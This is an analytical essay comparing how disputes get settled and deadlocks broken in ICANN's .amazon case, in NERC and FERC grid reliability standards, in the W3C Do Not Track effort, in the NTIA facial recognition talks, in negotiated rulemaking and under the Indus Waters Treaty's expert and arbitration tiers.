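The online retailer Amazon applied in 2012 to run .amazon and its Japanese and Chinese equivalents. Brazil and Peru objected that the name belonged to the Amazon region. According to DomainingAfrica's *AMAZON Final Hearing scheduled for 1-2 May 2017*, the two countries relied on a principle that new domains should not use the names of places or peoples without approval from the governments concerned. Amazon replied that no national or international law gave a country rights to the word.

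The existence of such a law is a legal question, but a technical panel couldn't have settled the normative question of whether a company should control a name that millions of people associate with their home. ICANN had appointed an independent objector to challenge applications on the public's behalf, but the objection to .amazon failed. In 2013 the governments advised by consensus against the applications. Under ICANN's rules for new domains, such advice created a strong presumption against approval, and a committee of the board refused the applications in May 2014.

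Amazon asked for an independent review in March 2016. In its brief, Amazon (2017) called the governments' advice a "political veto" and argued that they had never agreed on a reason for it. The arbitrators held a hearing in May 2017 and ruled in July. A majority found that the board had given "complete deference" to the governments on whether there was a good public policy reason to refuse Amazon (quoted in Domain Mondo, *New gTLD .AMAZON IRP Final Declaration, What Happens Next?*, 2017). The majority held that the board should have judged the reasons for itself. The Independent Review Process panel (2017) also criticised the governments' committee for not letting Amazon submit a written statement before giving its advice, but rejected Amazon's claim that ICANN had treated it worse than other applicants.

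The arbitrators recommended that ICANN's board promptly reconsider Amazon's applications and explain any new refusal, but they did not award Amazon the domain. The governments' advice, "standing alone", could not replace the board's own decision, according to DomainingAfrica's *Amazon beats ICANN on Amazon gTLD*. ICANN also had to pay about $320,000 for the arbitration.

Amazon wrote to the board in September asking for immediate approval. Digital Watch's *New ICANN resolution on .amazon* reports that the board instead asked one of its committees for options. ICANN then sought more information from the governments and helped the two sides negotiate, but they reached no agreement. BTW Media's *Who could authorise Amazon* reports that on 15 May 2019 the board accepted Amazon's proposed safeguards and found no public policy reason to stop the applications. That was five years after the first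 refusal and almost two years after the arbitrators had asked for prompt action. Amazon eventually got the domain under a contract with public interest commitments.

The earlier payoff example helps explain the delay. After May 2014, the applications would stay refused unless someone changed the decision. Brazil and Peru could keep the result they preferred by doing nothing, so they had little reason to compromise. The arbitrators' ruling made approval more likely and gave the governments a reason to bargain, but it set no deadline. The board could keep the .amazon talks going, whereas it had to decide on .travel within 30 days of the panel's report.

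The comparison is somewhat unfair to ICANN because Tralliance wanted a service that mattered to few people outside the company, while .amazon involved national governments and one of the world's largest companies. A deadline might have forced an earlier decision on .amazon, but it might also have made the governments angrier or produced a worse contract. Even so, the arbitrators took about 16 months from Amazon's filing to their ruling, and the board then took another 22 months to act on it.

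### Whether governments are a backstop

The Governmental Advisory Committee can make one outcome much harder for the board to choose, but it cannot impose or approve a decision. It is therefore an unusually powerful participant rather than a government backstop. In the .amazon dispute it also acted as an interested party, because the governments that led the opposition wanted to keep Amazon from getting the name.

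ICANN's board comes closer to being the backstop because it can settle a dispute and enforce the result through its contracts, which the group that tried to agree on web tracking standards could not do. But the board is not a public authority, and no electorate can remove it. The .amazon ruling left 16 directors to decide whether governments' public policy reasons were good enough. People who think elected governments should settle questions of value may think this reverses the proper roles.

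The strongest reply is that the committee gave the board little basis for deferring to it. The committee heard Brazil and Peru but refused Amazon's written statement, and it gave little reasoning. A decision by governments is not automatically fair or carefully considered. Many committee members may have had no view on the name and gone along with colleagues who did. The arbitrators let the board give weight to the committee's advice, as long as the board also examined the reasons for it.

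The competition authorities are a real public backstop because they can enforce laws that bind both registries and ICANN. But they have had little to do with new registry services, either because few services threatened competition or because ICANN's general counsel seldom thought they did. National laws are another backstop, but one country's law cannot easily settle who runs a domain used worldwide.

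Governments still advise ICANN on larger questions. Murphy (2025), who covers the domain industry, reports that in June 2025 their committee called for more work on phishing and other abuse before ICANN added new top-level domains. The United States appeared to have pushed hardest for this. The advice combined the factual question of how much phishing new domains cause with the policy question of how much is tolerable in return for more choice of names.

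### Evidence of capture

Registries have several ways to influence the people who judge them. Registries and registrars pay the fees that make up most of ICANN's income. Registries can also reject a candidate for chair of the technical panel, and the chair selects the other members. ICANN's *Registry Services Technical Evaluation Panel* (2019) lists members who worked in the domain industry, including one at Japan's national registry. The rules bar reviewers with an existing conflict of interest but do not mention past jobs or hopes of future ones.

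None of this seems to have helped Tralliance, since the industry engineers who reviewed its proposal rejected it. They may have been strict partly because the wildcard would have burdened other companies, such as email and internet providers. Reviewers from a divided industry are less likely to favour a single firm than those from an industry with only a few members, and the panel is too large for any one registry to fill. The high approval rate is also weak evidence of capture when most requests are routine.

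Prices are a more serious concern. In 2019 ICANN renewed the contracts for .org, .info and .biz without price controls. Registries stood to gain, and existing owners of those names could not easily move. The procedure for new services did not apply because this was a contract renewal. The registrar Namecheap asked for an independent review, and the arbitrators issued their recommendations in December 2022. ICANN's board was still considering how to respond in November 2024 (ICANN, 2024). ICANN may have had good reasons for dropping the controls, but the decision bypassed both the technical panel and the automatic referral to competition authorities.

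In 2024 three campaign groups accused ICANN and Verisign of operating as a cartel. They cited a 2020 contract renegotiation in which Verisign agreed to pay ICANN $5 million a year for five years, officially for security and stability work. Domain Incite wrote that the arrangement looked terrible but doubted the cartel claim, because ICANN had just laid off 33 employees to save money. The payments show a conflict of interest, since a regulator should not depend on side payments from the largest company it oversees, but they do not show that Verisign bought a particular decision.

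Companies also have votes on ICANN's board. Murphy (2025), in *Amazon lawyer DiBiase elected to ICANN board*, reports that registries and registrars elected a senior Amazon lawyer to the seat they share. ICANN gives them that seat openly, and one of 16 directors cannot decide much alone. The arrangement would be harder to defend if the lawyer took part in a decision about an Amazon domain.

The refusal of .amazon in 2014 is the best evidence that governments captured a decision. Two governments persuaded the others not to object, and the board then accepted the outcome without examining the reasons for it. The arbitrators later corrected this, but only because Amazon could afford years of litigation. A small business or community group would probably have given up.

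Some people feared that the 2016 reforms would make such cases more common. The Noncommercial Stakeholder Group had called a proposal to raise the threshold for rejecting governments' advice "a terrible idea" that would shift power away from ICANN's other participants. The final rule raised the threshold by only one vote, and it applies only when no government objects, so a single government can keep advice from getting special weight. This safeguard protects companies and users best when at least one government shares their view.

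Outsiders have paid too little attention to the technical procedure to be much of a check on either side. ICANN's forum for comments on new services received 36 comments on 11 requests between 2007 and 2015, and one comment in 2017.

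## Electric grid and web tracking standards, with and without a regulator to break deadlock

ICANN can enforce its decisions through contracts, but most technical standards bodies need someone else to make companies follow their standards. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes reliability standards for the power grid, and a federal regulator can order it to produce one. At the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which writes web standards, a working group spent more than seven years on a way for people to tell websites not to track them. No regulator could require companies to adopt the result, and the working group closed in 2019 without an adopted standard.

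### How the grid industry votes

NERC is a private non-profit body and, like FINRA, needs federal approval for its rules. Once the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves a standard, American companies that own, run or use the main power grid must obey it.

A drafting team of mostly industry engineers writes each standard and invites comments. The standard then needs two-thirds approval in a vote. NERC's *Request for Feedback* (2025) lists ten groups of voters, called segments, which include transmission owners, generators, large and small electricity users, and government bodies.

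NERC weights the votes so that a large segment can't swamp the others. A segment with ten or more voters has a weight of 1, however many voters it has. A smaller segment has a weight of 0.1 for each voter. Suppose three segments vote on a rule that would cost generators money:

| Segment | Voters | In favour | Weight | Weighted votes in favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generators | 100 | 20 | 1 | 0.2 |
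| Grid operators | 10 | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Small electricity users | 3 | 3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The rule gets 1.5 out of 2.3, or 65%, and narrowly fails. In a simple headcount, it would have got only 29%. But if seven more small users had joined and voted for it, it would have passed with 73%.

Low turnout among consumers can therefore change the result, and both consumer segments are chronically short of members. Four of the ten segments have never reached their full weight, and the number of registered voters fell by 15% between 2017 and 2024. Some organisations told NERC that they could no longer keep up with the work.

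These votes don't separate factual questions from normative ones. A generating company that votes no may think the standard won't work, or that it will work but cost too much.

### What happens when voters refuse

FERC can approve a standard or send it back. It can also order NERC to write one on a specific matter by a deadline, as it did for data centres in its *Order Directing the North American Electric Reliability Corporation to File Reliability Standard(s)* (2026). It cannot write the standard itself, and by law it must give "due weight" to NERC's technical expertise. This separates policy from engineering better than the ballot does, because FERC decides which dangers need a rule and NERC works out the technical requirements.

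However, FERC could order a standard and the industry could vote it down. Section 321 of NERC's rules deals with this problem. If voters reject a standard that FERC has ordered, NERC's board of trustees, who must be independent of the industry, can take over in one of two ways:

- It can call a public technical conference, have the draft revised and hold one more vote. The board may then adopt the standard if at least 60% approve. The whole process has to finish within 45 days.
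- It can have a new draft prepared, invite public comments and adopt the standard without another vote.

The board had this power for more than a decade before using it. It then used it twice in five months.

The first case concerned solar farms, wind farms and batteries, which connect to the grid through electronic devices called inverters. Some inverters disconnect during a brief disturbance, and if many do so at once, a small fault can become a large loss of power. In 2023 FERC ordered standards to keep them connected, with the first due by 4 November 2024. The industry rejected the draft in several ballots. NERC warned voters in *Project 2020-02 Modifications to PRC-024 (Generator Ride-through)* (2024) that the ballot closing on 12 August 2024 was the last ordinary one and that the board might act.

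The draft failed again. Three days after voting closed, the board invoked Section 321, according to NERC's *Board Invokes Special Standards Authority for First Time* (2024). The board held the conference in early September, and the final vote closed on 30 September. The revised draft passed, and FERC (2025) approved it the following July. Voters may have given in because the board could now accept a lower vote, but the draft had also changed.

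### The cold-weather standard

The board went further in the second case. Power stations had failed in several winter storms because their equipment froze, and FERC wanted stricter rules for preparing stations for cold weather.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June 2024 | FERC approves the existing standard but orders changes in five areas by 27 March 2025 |
| 20 December 2024 | A ballot on the revised standard closes with 44.54% approval |
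| 10 January 2025 | NERC's board invokes Section 321 |
| 27 January to 12 March 2025 | The public comments on a new draft |
| April 2025 | NERC submits the standard to FERC |
| September 2025 | FERC approves it but changes the date on which it takes effect |

One of the changes concerned when a power station's owner could declare that a constraint prevented it from fixing a freezing problem. Engineers can say whether a heater would keep a valve from freezing, but deciding when its cost should excuse the owner from installing it is a value judgment, because the owner pays for the heater while the public suffers if there is a blackout.

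The definition of extreme cold also combined a measurement with a value judgement. It used the temperature that marks off the coldest 0.2% of a site's hours in December, January and February since 2000, or about four hours a winter. Anyone with the weather records can calculate that temperature, but choosing 0.2% rather than 0.1% means deciding how rare a freeze the public should expect power stations to survive.

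NERC reported that approval in the December vote was only about two percentage points higher than in the previous one. Approval was still well below even the 60% that the board could accept after a conference, so the board skipped the second vote. The industry still had some influence over the text, because members of the Standards Committee and the original drafting team helped NERC's staff write the new draft.

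FERC (2025) approved the standard but told NERC to collect data on how owners used the constraint declarations, which was a sensible way to handle a remaining disagreement. If owners rarely claim a constraint, there is much less reason to worry that the exception is too generous. If they claim one often, FERC has evidence for ordering another revision.

NERC expanded the board's powers beyond Section 321 in 2023 by adding Section 322, which lets the board order a standard it considers essential for reliability without waiting for FERC. The change could reduce stakeholder input, an obvious objection that JD Supra's *FERC Approves Potential Reduction of Stakeholder Input in Reliability Standard Development* raises in its headline. If the board overrides the industry too often, engineers may stop volunteering for drafting teams, and NERC would have trouble replacing them.

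### Do Not Track

The W3C formed its Tracking Protection Working Group in 2011, when American regulators and some members of Congress were calling for a simple way to opt out of online tracking. The group wanted users to be able to change one setting and have their browser send a "Do Not Track" signal to every website.

The group made good progress on technical questions, such as how to write the signal, how a website should reply and how a user could make an exception for a particular site. According to W3C's *Do Not Track and the GDPR* (2018), the group had largely finished the technical specification by 2013, and all major browsers came to support the signal.

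The group used a separate document, *Tracking Compliance and Scope* (Doty, West and colleagues, 2019), to answer the harder question of what a website had to do when it received the signal. Privacy groups wanted companies to stop collecting records of what people did across different websites. Advertisers were more willing to stop using those records to target advertisements, but wanted to keep collecting data for other purposes, such as measuring audiences and detecting fraud. An expert panel could have found out how much data fraud detection needs, but it couldn't have decided how much privacy people should give up to support free websites.

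Browser makers became part of the dispute in 2012, when Microsoft announced that Internet Explorer 10 would send the signal unless the user turned it off. Advertisers said they would not honour it because it would express Microsoft's preference rather than the user's. This was a mixed question of fact and policy. A survey could have estimated how many users wanted the signal on, but somebody would still have had to decide what to assume about people who never changed the setting.

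In July 2013 the group's chairs rejected a proposal from the advertising industry, and the Digital Advertising Alliance, the industry's main self-regulatory body, left in September. The remaining members continued, but most websites ignored the signal. Advertisers preferred this default outcome to any version of the standard that privacy groups would accept.

Privacy groups had trouble keeping up, as civil society groups did on Europe's AI standards committee. Lee Tien of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, started W3C's Do-Not-Track Community Group for organisations that could not attend the main group's calls and meetings.

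In its last two years, the group tried to make the signal useful for complying with European privacy law. This might have given the signal the legal support it lacked, but the law did not require websites to accept this particular signal. The group closed on 17 January 2019, and W3C published the specification as a "Note" rather than a standard. W3C's *Tracking Preference Expression (DNT)* attributes this to a lack of deployment and of any sign that more was planned.

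Participants even disagreed about why the standard had not been widely adopted. Two members proposed to write that too few W3C members had been willing to implement it. Seltzer, who worked for W3C, replied that the problem was too few willing websites. She had a point, since browsers already sent the signal and websites had no obligation to respond.

### The walkout from the facial recognition talks

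The US government had a similar failure with facial recognition. In 2014 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, invited companies and privacy groups to write a voluntary code of conduct. The NTIA ran the meetings but had no power to impose a code if the meetings failed.

After 16 months, nine privacy and consumer groups walked out of the facial recognition talks. They had asked the companies to accept that people should be able to walk down a public street without unknown companies identifying them by name. According to IAPP, they could not get agreement "even with that basic, specific premise". An industry group said in AFP's *Privacy groups quit US talks on facial recognition tech* (2015) that agreement was still possible on openness, notice, data security and control over sharing. Those were real concessions, but they left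 out the main issue of whether a company needed permission to identify someone.

Grant (2015), in *Statement by Susan Grant on the Decision to Withdraw*, blamed companies' lack of incentive to accept limits on their business. Grant worked for the Consumer Federation of America, one of the groups that left the talks. Her explanation fits the payoff account of deadlock, because companies could carry on as before if the talks failed.

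Alvaro Bedoya, a privacy scholar who also took part in the talks, said in CIO's *Privacy groups to quit US talks on facial recognition standards* that most leading companies already asked customers before turning facial recognition on, and that their trade associations were defending a weaker position than the companies' own practice. He attributed that practice to state laws as well as good business sense. Illinois, for example, already required consent. If he was right, binding laws in a few states had protected people more than 16 months of voluntary talks in Washington.

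The NTIA continued without the groups, and the remaining participants published guidelines in 2016 that did not require consent. The walkout made the process somewhat less legitimate but did not change the default.

### Did the regulator make the difference?

Having a regulator that could break a deadlock may not be the only reason grid standards succeeded while the privacy talks failed, because the industries differ in other ways. Everyone connected to a grid suffers when it fails, as more than 50 million people did in the blackout of August 2003, whereas many advertisers would have lost money if Do Not Track had worked. Grid companies can also often recover the cost of new equipment from their customers, and they can't leave the grid if they dislike a standard.

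The industry's shared interest in preventing winter blackouts was not enough to pass the cold-weather standard, and more than half of the weighted vote went against it. Each owner would have paid for its own heaters, while everyone on the grid would have shared the benefit.

The history of the grid is also hard to explain by shared interest alone. Before Congress changed the law in 2005, NERC's standards were voluntary. The industry agreed on them, but investigators found that companies had broken several before the 2003 blackout. Similarly, engineers agreed on a Do Not Track signal, but websites ignored it. A regulator may therefore matter at least as much for making companies follow a standard as for getting them to agree on one.

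NERC's record also allows a comparison within one industry. In May 2023, following recommendations from its own technical experts, NERC began revising a standard on how companies report sudden losses of solar, wind and battery power. NERC's *Board of Trustees Mid-year Meeting* (2026) shows that the first draft got only 32% approval and that the final version reached the board in June 2026, three years after the project began. The cold-weather revision, which had a FERC deadline, took about ten months from order to submission. Two standards can't prove much, and the reporting rule may have seemed less urgent, but it shows that grid companies can overcome a bad first vote without Section 321, given enough time.

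FERC's orders don't always meet resistance either. Two other projects due in November 2024 passed their ordinary ballots, and so did later standards in the same series, according to Texas RE's *NERC Standards Development Update for FERC Order 901*. The voters may have compromised because the board had shown that it would override them, or they may have found these standards acceptable.

The rules for data centres raise the same doubt. NERC found that large computing sites had repeatedly disconnected from the grid without warning, which can destabilise it. By March 2026, NERC already planned to submit its first standards by the end of the year. In July, FERC made that date compulsory because it wanted "greater certainty than provided by voluntary timelines". Walton (2026), in *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*, reported that the standards had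 passed their final ballot by mid-October. They would cover computing sites that draw at least 50 megawatts and connect to high-voltage lines. Patel (2026), in *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*, reports that NERC sent its proposal to FERC in November. NERC might have met its own deadline without the order, but anyone hoping to delay the standards had less reason to try after July.

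The cold-weather standard is the strongest evidence that outside authority can break a deadlock. Voters had rejected two drafts, and the standard reached FERC only because the board no longer needed their approval. There is weaker evidence that the threat of being bypassed makes voters compromise, because the ride-through draft changed between votes and voters may have been responding to those changes.

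### Whether a fallback saves time or lawsuits

American agencies have also tried negotiated rulemaking, in which an agency forms a committee of affected groups and tries to reach consensus on a proposed rule. If the committee can't agree, the agency can write the rule itself in the usual way. This is a stronger fallback than FERC's, because the agency doesn't need anyone else to produce a draft.

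Supporters expected negotiation to produce rules faster and with fewer lawsuits, and Congress endorsed the method in 1990. In *Assessing Consensus*, the legal scholar Cary Coglianese (1997) found that negotiation had neither saved appreciable time nor reduced lawsuits. Opponents had gone to court over 6 of the Environmental Protection Agency's 12 negotiated rules, a higher rate than for the agency's rules overall.

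Twelve rules are too few for a precise comparison. If 30% of ordinary rules faced a challenge, for example, chance alone would produce six or more challenges among twelve rules about 12% of the time. Philip Harter, a lawyer who helped develop negotiated rulemaking, also disputed how Coglianese had measured delays and counted lawsuits. Coglianese answered him at length in *Assessing the Advocacy of Negotiated Rulemaking* (2001). Still, the figures make it hard to argue that negotiation greatly reduced litigation.

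Coglianese thought negotiation could create new disputes. People left off the committee can object to their exclusion, and members can disagree about what they agreed to or complain that the final rule departs from it. A member who dislikes the result can still go to court, so the agency's power to finish the rule does not end the dispute.

He compared negotiated rules with ordinary ones, and the agency could write the rule itself in both cases, so his study does not show that fallbacks are useless. Measuring a fallback's effect would require comparing negotiations that had one with negotiations that didn't, such as the facial recognition talks. But his results are evidence against expecting a fallback to make negotiation quick or to keep the parties out of court.

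They also raise the question of why an agency that can write a rule itself should negotiate at all. Congressional Research Service's *Negotiated Rulemaking* notes that advocates also expect more creative and effective rules, a benefit that rulemaking time and the number of lawsuits don't measure. That benefit matters more for the grid, where FERC depends on the industry's engineers to write the standard.

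## Sorting disputes under the Indus Waters Treaty

The Indus Waters Treaty of 1960 assigns each kind of disagreement between India and Pakistan to a particular body, yet the two countries have argued for more than ten years about which body should hear their dispute over two hydroelectric plants. An American grid company, by contrast, knows where to go next if it loses an argument at one level, because the law puts FERC above NERC. The treaty binds only states and gives no role to companies or civil society groups, but it is worth studying because few agreements set out the tiers of a dispute procedure so explicitly.

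The treaty gives India the three eastern rivers of the Indus system and Pakistan most of the water in the three western ones. India lies upstream on the western rivers and may build hydroelectric plants there, within design limits. The limits matter to Pakistan because a dam with a large reservoir or deep outlets could let India hold water back or release it suddenly.

### The three tiers

| Stage | Who hears it | Who appoints them | What binds the countries |
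|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Permanent Indus Commission | Each government appoints one commissioner | Whatever both commissioners agree |
| Difference | A neutral expert, who is an engineer | The two governments, or the World Bank if they can't agree within a month | The expert's decision on that particular matter |
| Dispute | A court of arbitration with seven members, both lawyers and engineers | Each government appoints two, and three neutral "umpires" complete the court | The court's award |

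If the commissioners fail to agree on a question, it becomes a "difference". Either commissioner can ask for an expert if the difference concerns one of 23 listed technical subjects, such as whether a plant's design complies with the treaty. A difference becomes a "dispute" if it is not on the list, or if the expert decides that a court should hear it. The governments are supposed to negotiate before anyone sets up the court.

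If India and Pakistan can't agree on the umpires, they draw lots to decide which outsiders will choose them. According to the *Award on the Competence of the Court* (Permanent Court of Arbitration, 2023), the 2016 draw selected the president of the World Bank, the head of Imperial College London and the Chief Justice of the United States. The Permanent Court of Arbitration, in The Hague, is the secretariat for these cases and does not decide them.

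The two governments made the main value judgement in 1960, when they agreed how much control India could have over the western rivers. Since then the experts and courts have mostly had to decide what the treaty means and whether a particular dam complies with it, so the tiers don't separate facts from values.

The expert decides whether a difference is on the technical list, and the court decides whether it is competent to hear a dispute. But the treaty gives nobody the power to choose between them if both accept the same case. The World Bank, which helped negotiate the treaty and signed it, describes its role as "limited and procedural".

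### An engineer decides the Baglihar case

The countries first used the expert tier for Baglihar, an Indian plant on the Chenab river. Pakistan asked for an expert in January 2005, and the World Bank appointed Raymond Lafitte, a Swiss engineer. He gave his decision on 12 February 2007.

An engineer could settle most of the issues by calculation. India wanted to store about 37.5 million cubic metres of water for daily operation, Pakistan argued for about 6.2 million, and Lafitte allowed about 32.6 million. He told India to lower the top of the dam by 1.5 metres and raise the turbine intakes by 3 metres. He rejected Pakistan's objection to the gates on the spillway, which lets floodwater past the dam. Both governments accepted the result.

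One issue also required Lafitte to interpret the treaty. Himalayan rivers carry a lot of sediment, which gradually fills reservoirs. Engineers can flush it out by opening deep outlets and drawing the water down, but the same outlets give India more control over the river. The treaty allows outlets below the normal operating level only if they are necessary for sediment control or another technical purpose, and they must be as small and as high as "sound and economical design" permits. Lafitte interpreted this rule in light of modern engineering practice, which favoured deep outlets and flushing.

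Lafitte was well qualified to say that flushing works, but he could hardly have judged the outlets without also deciding whether India and Pakistan had agreed to allow flushing, which was a legal question. The case therefore included a mixed question of the kind that troubled the designers of the science court.

### The Kishenganga court disagrees

In May 2010 Pakistan started an arbitration over another Indian plant, Kishenganga. Pakistan asked whether India could divert water from one tributary to another. It also asked whether India could flush out sediment by lowering a reservoir below its "dead storage" level, under which water normally stays in place. India objected that an expert should decide the second question. The court heard it anyway, because neither commissioner had asked for an expert.

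In February 2013 the court allowed the diversion, provided India kept a minimum flow in the river. But it prohibited lowering a reservoir below dead storage except in an unforeseen emergency. It found that India could control sediment in other ways, and that good engineering practice couldn't override the treaty's limits.

The court left the Baglihar decision binding on both countries for that plant, but held that an expert's decision has no general value as a precedent for other plants. It described its own award as "binding on the general question presented", and Pakistan's commissioner later quoted that passage to his Indian counterpart.

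This ranking of the two bodies is reasonable, since an engineer who has studied one dam shouldn't settle the law for every future dam. But it also gave each country a reason to prefer one body, because the expert had interpreted the treaty in a way that suited India and the court in a way that suited Pakistan. A court could also set rules for plants that India hadn't yet built.

### Both countries change their position

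The next dispute concerned the design of Kishenganga, which the earlier court had not fully reviewed, and of Ratle, a larger plant on the Chenab. Letters that the Permanent Court of Arbitration published with the 2023 award show that both countries changed their minds about the expert.

In July 2015 Pakistan's commissioner asked the two governments to appoint a neutral expert. India's commissioner called the request "premature" and proposed more talks in the commission. Pakistan replied that it couldn't accept delay while construction continued, because India would then present it with finished plants.

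In February 2016 Pakistan withdrew the request, although the dams and the objections to them had barely changed. Pakistan's commissioner now described the issues as "substantially, if not predominantly, legal in nature" and wanted a court to hear them. India's commissioner answered in March that they were "purely technical and not legal in nature" and that an expert should hear them if anyone outside the commission had to.

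Both countries had respectable arguments. India still relied on the Baglihar decision to calculate storage, and Pakistan thought the Kishenganga court had rejected that decision's reasoning. This was a legal disagreement that would have come up again with each new plant. India replied that if Pakistan could turn the height of a dam or the size of a spillway into a general legal question, the commission and the expert would have almost nothing left to do.

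Negotiations in New Delhi failed in July 2016. On 19 August Pakistan requested a court of arbitration, and on 4 October India asked the World Bank to appoint an expert to answer several of the same questions.

### The World Bank's pause

The World Bank drew the lots for the court's umpires in November 2016, but on 12 December it paused all appointments. It feared that two bodies would reach contradictory decisions and endanger the treaty, and it wanted the countries to find another solution. They didn't, and the bank resumed the process on 31 March 2022.

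The bank had no authority to classify the dispute, and it probably meant the pause to be neutral. But the pause helped India, because the treaty did not require construction to stop while a case was pending. India opened the Kishenganga plant in 2018. *Indus Waters Treaty, 1960*, a Pakistani policy paper from 2022, says the pause did Pakistan "irreparable damage". That may be too strong, since an expert could still order changes to a finished plant, though changes cost far more after construction.

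### Two cases at once

In October 2022 the bank appointed Michel Lino, an engineer, as the neutral expert and Sean Murphy, an American law professor, as chairman of the court. India took part in the expert's case, which it had requested, but refused to recognise the court or appoint the two arbitrators it was entitled to choose, so the court had five members instead of seven.

In February 2023 Murphy asked Lino whether he would consider coordinating the two cases. India opposed the idea, and in May Lino declined it for the time being.

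In July 2023 the court ruled unanimously on its own competence. According to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *The Court of Arbitration Renders its Award on Competence* (2023), it held that a country can take a dispute directly to a court as long as neither commissioner has already asked for an expert. India had made no such request by 19 August 2016. India thought a dispute had to go through an expert first, and the treaty's text gave this view some support. The Jamaica Gleaner's *Indus Waters Treaty* (2026) gives a similar reading, in which a dispute arises only if the subject is not on the technical list or if the expert refers it upwards.

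The court's interpretation prevents a country from stopping an arbitration by asking for an expert after it has begun. But it also makes the classification of a dispute depend partly on which country files its request first. If India had asked for an expert on 18 August, the court probably could not have taken the case, even though the questions would have been the same.

In January 2025 Lino ruled that he was competent to decide all the points India had put to him. Two bodies now had authority over some of the same design questions, and each had found that it was competent under its own part of the treaty.

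The two bodies have avoided open conflict so far. The court said that each should respect the other's work, and it began with general questions about the treaty that were not before Lino. It issued an award on those questions in August 2025 and another in May 2026 on the maximum amount of water a plant may store for daily operation. Lino invited both countries to comment on the first award before he decided about the two plants. It is sensible for the court to interpret the rules and the engineer to apply them, but this arrangement depends on the good sense of the people involved.

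### India suspends the treaty

Pakistan asked Lino to obtain a promise that India wouldn't pour concrete for part of the Ratle spillway until after his next site visit. On 11 April 2025 he replied that he had no power to do so, according to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Developments since the Issuance of the Decision on Competence* (2026). He warned that India might finish the spillway and intakes before his final decision and then have to alter them. India had assured him that it understood his decision would be binding, so he did not pursue the matter further.

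Twelve days later, just after gunmen killed 26 people at Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir, India announced that it was holding the treaty "in abeyance". India blamed Pakistan for the attack, which Pakistan denied involvement in. India said the suspension would last until Pakistan "credibly and irrevocably" gave up support for cross-border terrorism, according to Dawn's *Pakistan hails Hague court’s supplemental award in Indus Waters case*. No ruling by an expert or court under the treaty could meet that condition, because it did not concern dams.

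India then asked Lino to suspend the case it had started. He refused in June 2025, because suspending it would have let one country decide when proceedings stopped and resumed. India withdrew, and he continued with Pakistan alone.

On 31 August 2026 the court ruled that the treaty was still in force and that neither country could suspend or end it alone. According to Ziegler's *Permanent Court of Arbitration (PCA) orders India to honor water-sharing agreement* (2026), it also barred India from raising the concrete at Ratle above a certain level and told it to report any changes to the construction schedule. The restrictions last until Lino's final decision, which, according to Nukta's *Hague court tells India to abide by Indus Waters Treaty* (2026), he expects to give in July 2027. Having two cases therefore helped Pakistan in one way, because the court could order temporary protection and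 the expert could not.

India rejected the ruling on the same day. The New Indian Express' *India rejects Hague court’s Indus Waters ruling, says it has ‘no jurisdiction’* (2026) reports that the foreign ministry called the court "illegally constituted" and said its decision would not affect India's projects or the suspension.

### Delay by classification

If Lino keeps to his timetable, Pakistan will get a decision about twelve years after it first asked for an expert, compared with two years for the Baglihar case. The World Bank paused the process for more than twice as long as the entire Baglihar case because the countries disagreed about which tier should handle the dispute. Classification does not explain the whole difference, since the new case covers two plants and Lino has also commissioned computer modelling.

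A country can benefit from an argument about classification without winning it, as long as the argument is good enough to make others hesitate. The overlap between the technical list and the court's powers gave India such an argument. India may sincerely have believed that engineers should judge spillways, but it could also keep building while everyone considered the point.

A warning that finished work may have to be changed discourages building only if the builder expects to obey the ruling. Suppose waiting for a decision would cost India 100 in lost electricity, rebuilding a spillway afterwards would cost 200, and India thinks it has a 60% chance of losing. If India would certainly obey, building now has an expected cost of 0.6 × 200 = 120, so waiting is cheaper. If there is only a 50% chance that it would obey, the expected cost falls to 0.5 × 120 = 60, so it builds. India's withdrawal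 therefore weakened the warning Lino had given a few days earlier.

### What leaving does to each tier

The court can work without India's participation more easily than the expert can. Its main task is to interpret a published treaty, and it can find India's views in old letters and earlier cases. The expert needs current information about the dams, much of which only India has. Lino ordered an updated construction schedule for Ratle in April 2025 and had not received it by January 2026. He did have India's first written submission and had inspected both plants in June 2024, so he had much more information than if India had withdrawn at the start.

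The expert has also decided to skip the second round of written arguments and any further site visits if India stays away. That saves time, but Pakistan's engineers now present their evidence without India's engineers there to challenge it. The expert can question them himself, though he may miss weaknesses that India's engineers would spot.

Neither body can make India comply, because India controls the construction sites and the treaty has no equivalent of a fine or of ICANN's power to enforce a contract. The rulings may still affect what lenders and other governments are willing to support. The court's awards would also put India at a disadvantage if it ever returns, because the court settled interpretations of the treaty without India's participation.

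### Possible remedies

The most direct way to settle disagreements over classification would be to have a single gatekeeper choose the tier, with that decision binding both the expert and the court. The World Bank would then have had no reason for its 2016 pause. The gatekeeper would need to understand both law and engineering, and each side would try hard to influence who was chosen, since the tier may largely determine the result. The gatekeeper would also have to decide early, before anyone knew which facts were in dispute.

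Under India's reading of the treaty, the expert would decide first who hears any dispute that might be on the technical list. This avoids creating a new office, but an engineer would have to decide which legal questions to give up. Lino took more than two years after his appointment to rule on his competence, and he kept every point. Under India's reading, the court might never have heard the general questions that matter most for future dams.

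A time limit would be simpler. The treaty gives governments a month to agree on an expert, but it set no limit for the bank, which paused for five years. ICANN's staff have 15 days to sort a request. Drafters could give the bank 60, and a case still unsorted by then would go automatically to a named tier. Choosing that tier would be difficult. India would have had a reason to prolong the argument after 2013 if unresolved cases went to an expert, as would Pakistan if they went to a court. The drafters would have to choose before either side knew which tier it preferred, as the two governments could have done in 1960.

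The countries could also accept parallel cases and agree which ruling prevails. The treaty already does this in part, since an expert's decision on a particular matter binds a later court. The court added in its August 2025 award that its interpretations control later cases. A complete rule would remove most of the danger of contradictory decisions that worried the World Bank. But the countries would pay for two sets of lawyers and engineers, and whichever country expected to do better before the higher body would want the lower one to wait. In late 2025 Pakistan asked Lino to rule quickly on some parts of Ratle's design but to postpone the issue of storage until the court had ruled on it. He refused to split the case, because the parts of a dam depend on one another and he might overlook something.

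A ban on construction during a case would do more than any of these to remove India's reward for delay, but Pakistan could then hold up a lawful plant for years by objecting to it. The court's order on Ratle is a reasonable compromise, since it limits the work that would be hardest to undo and expires when the expert decides.

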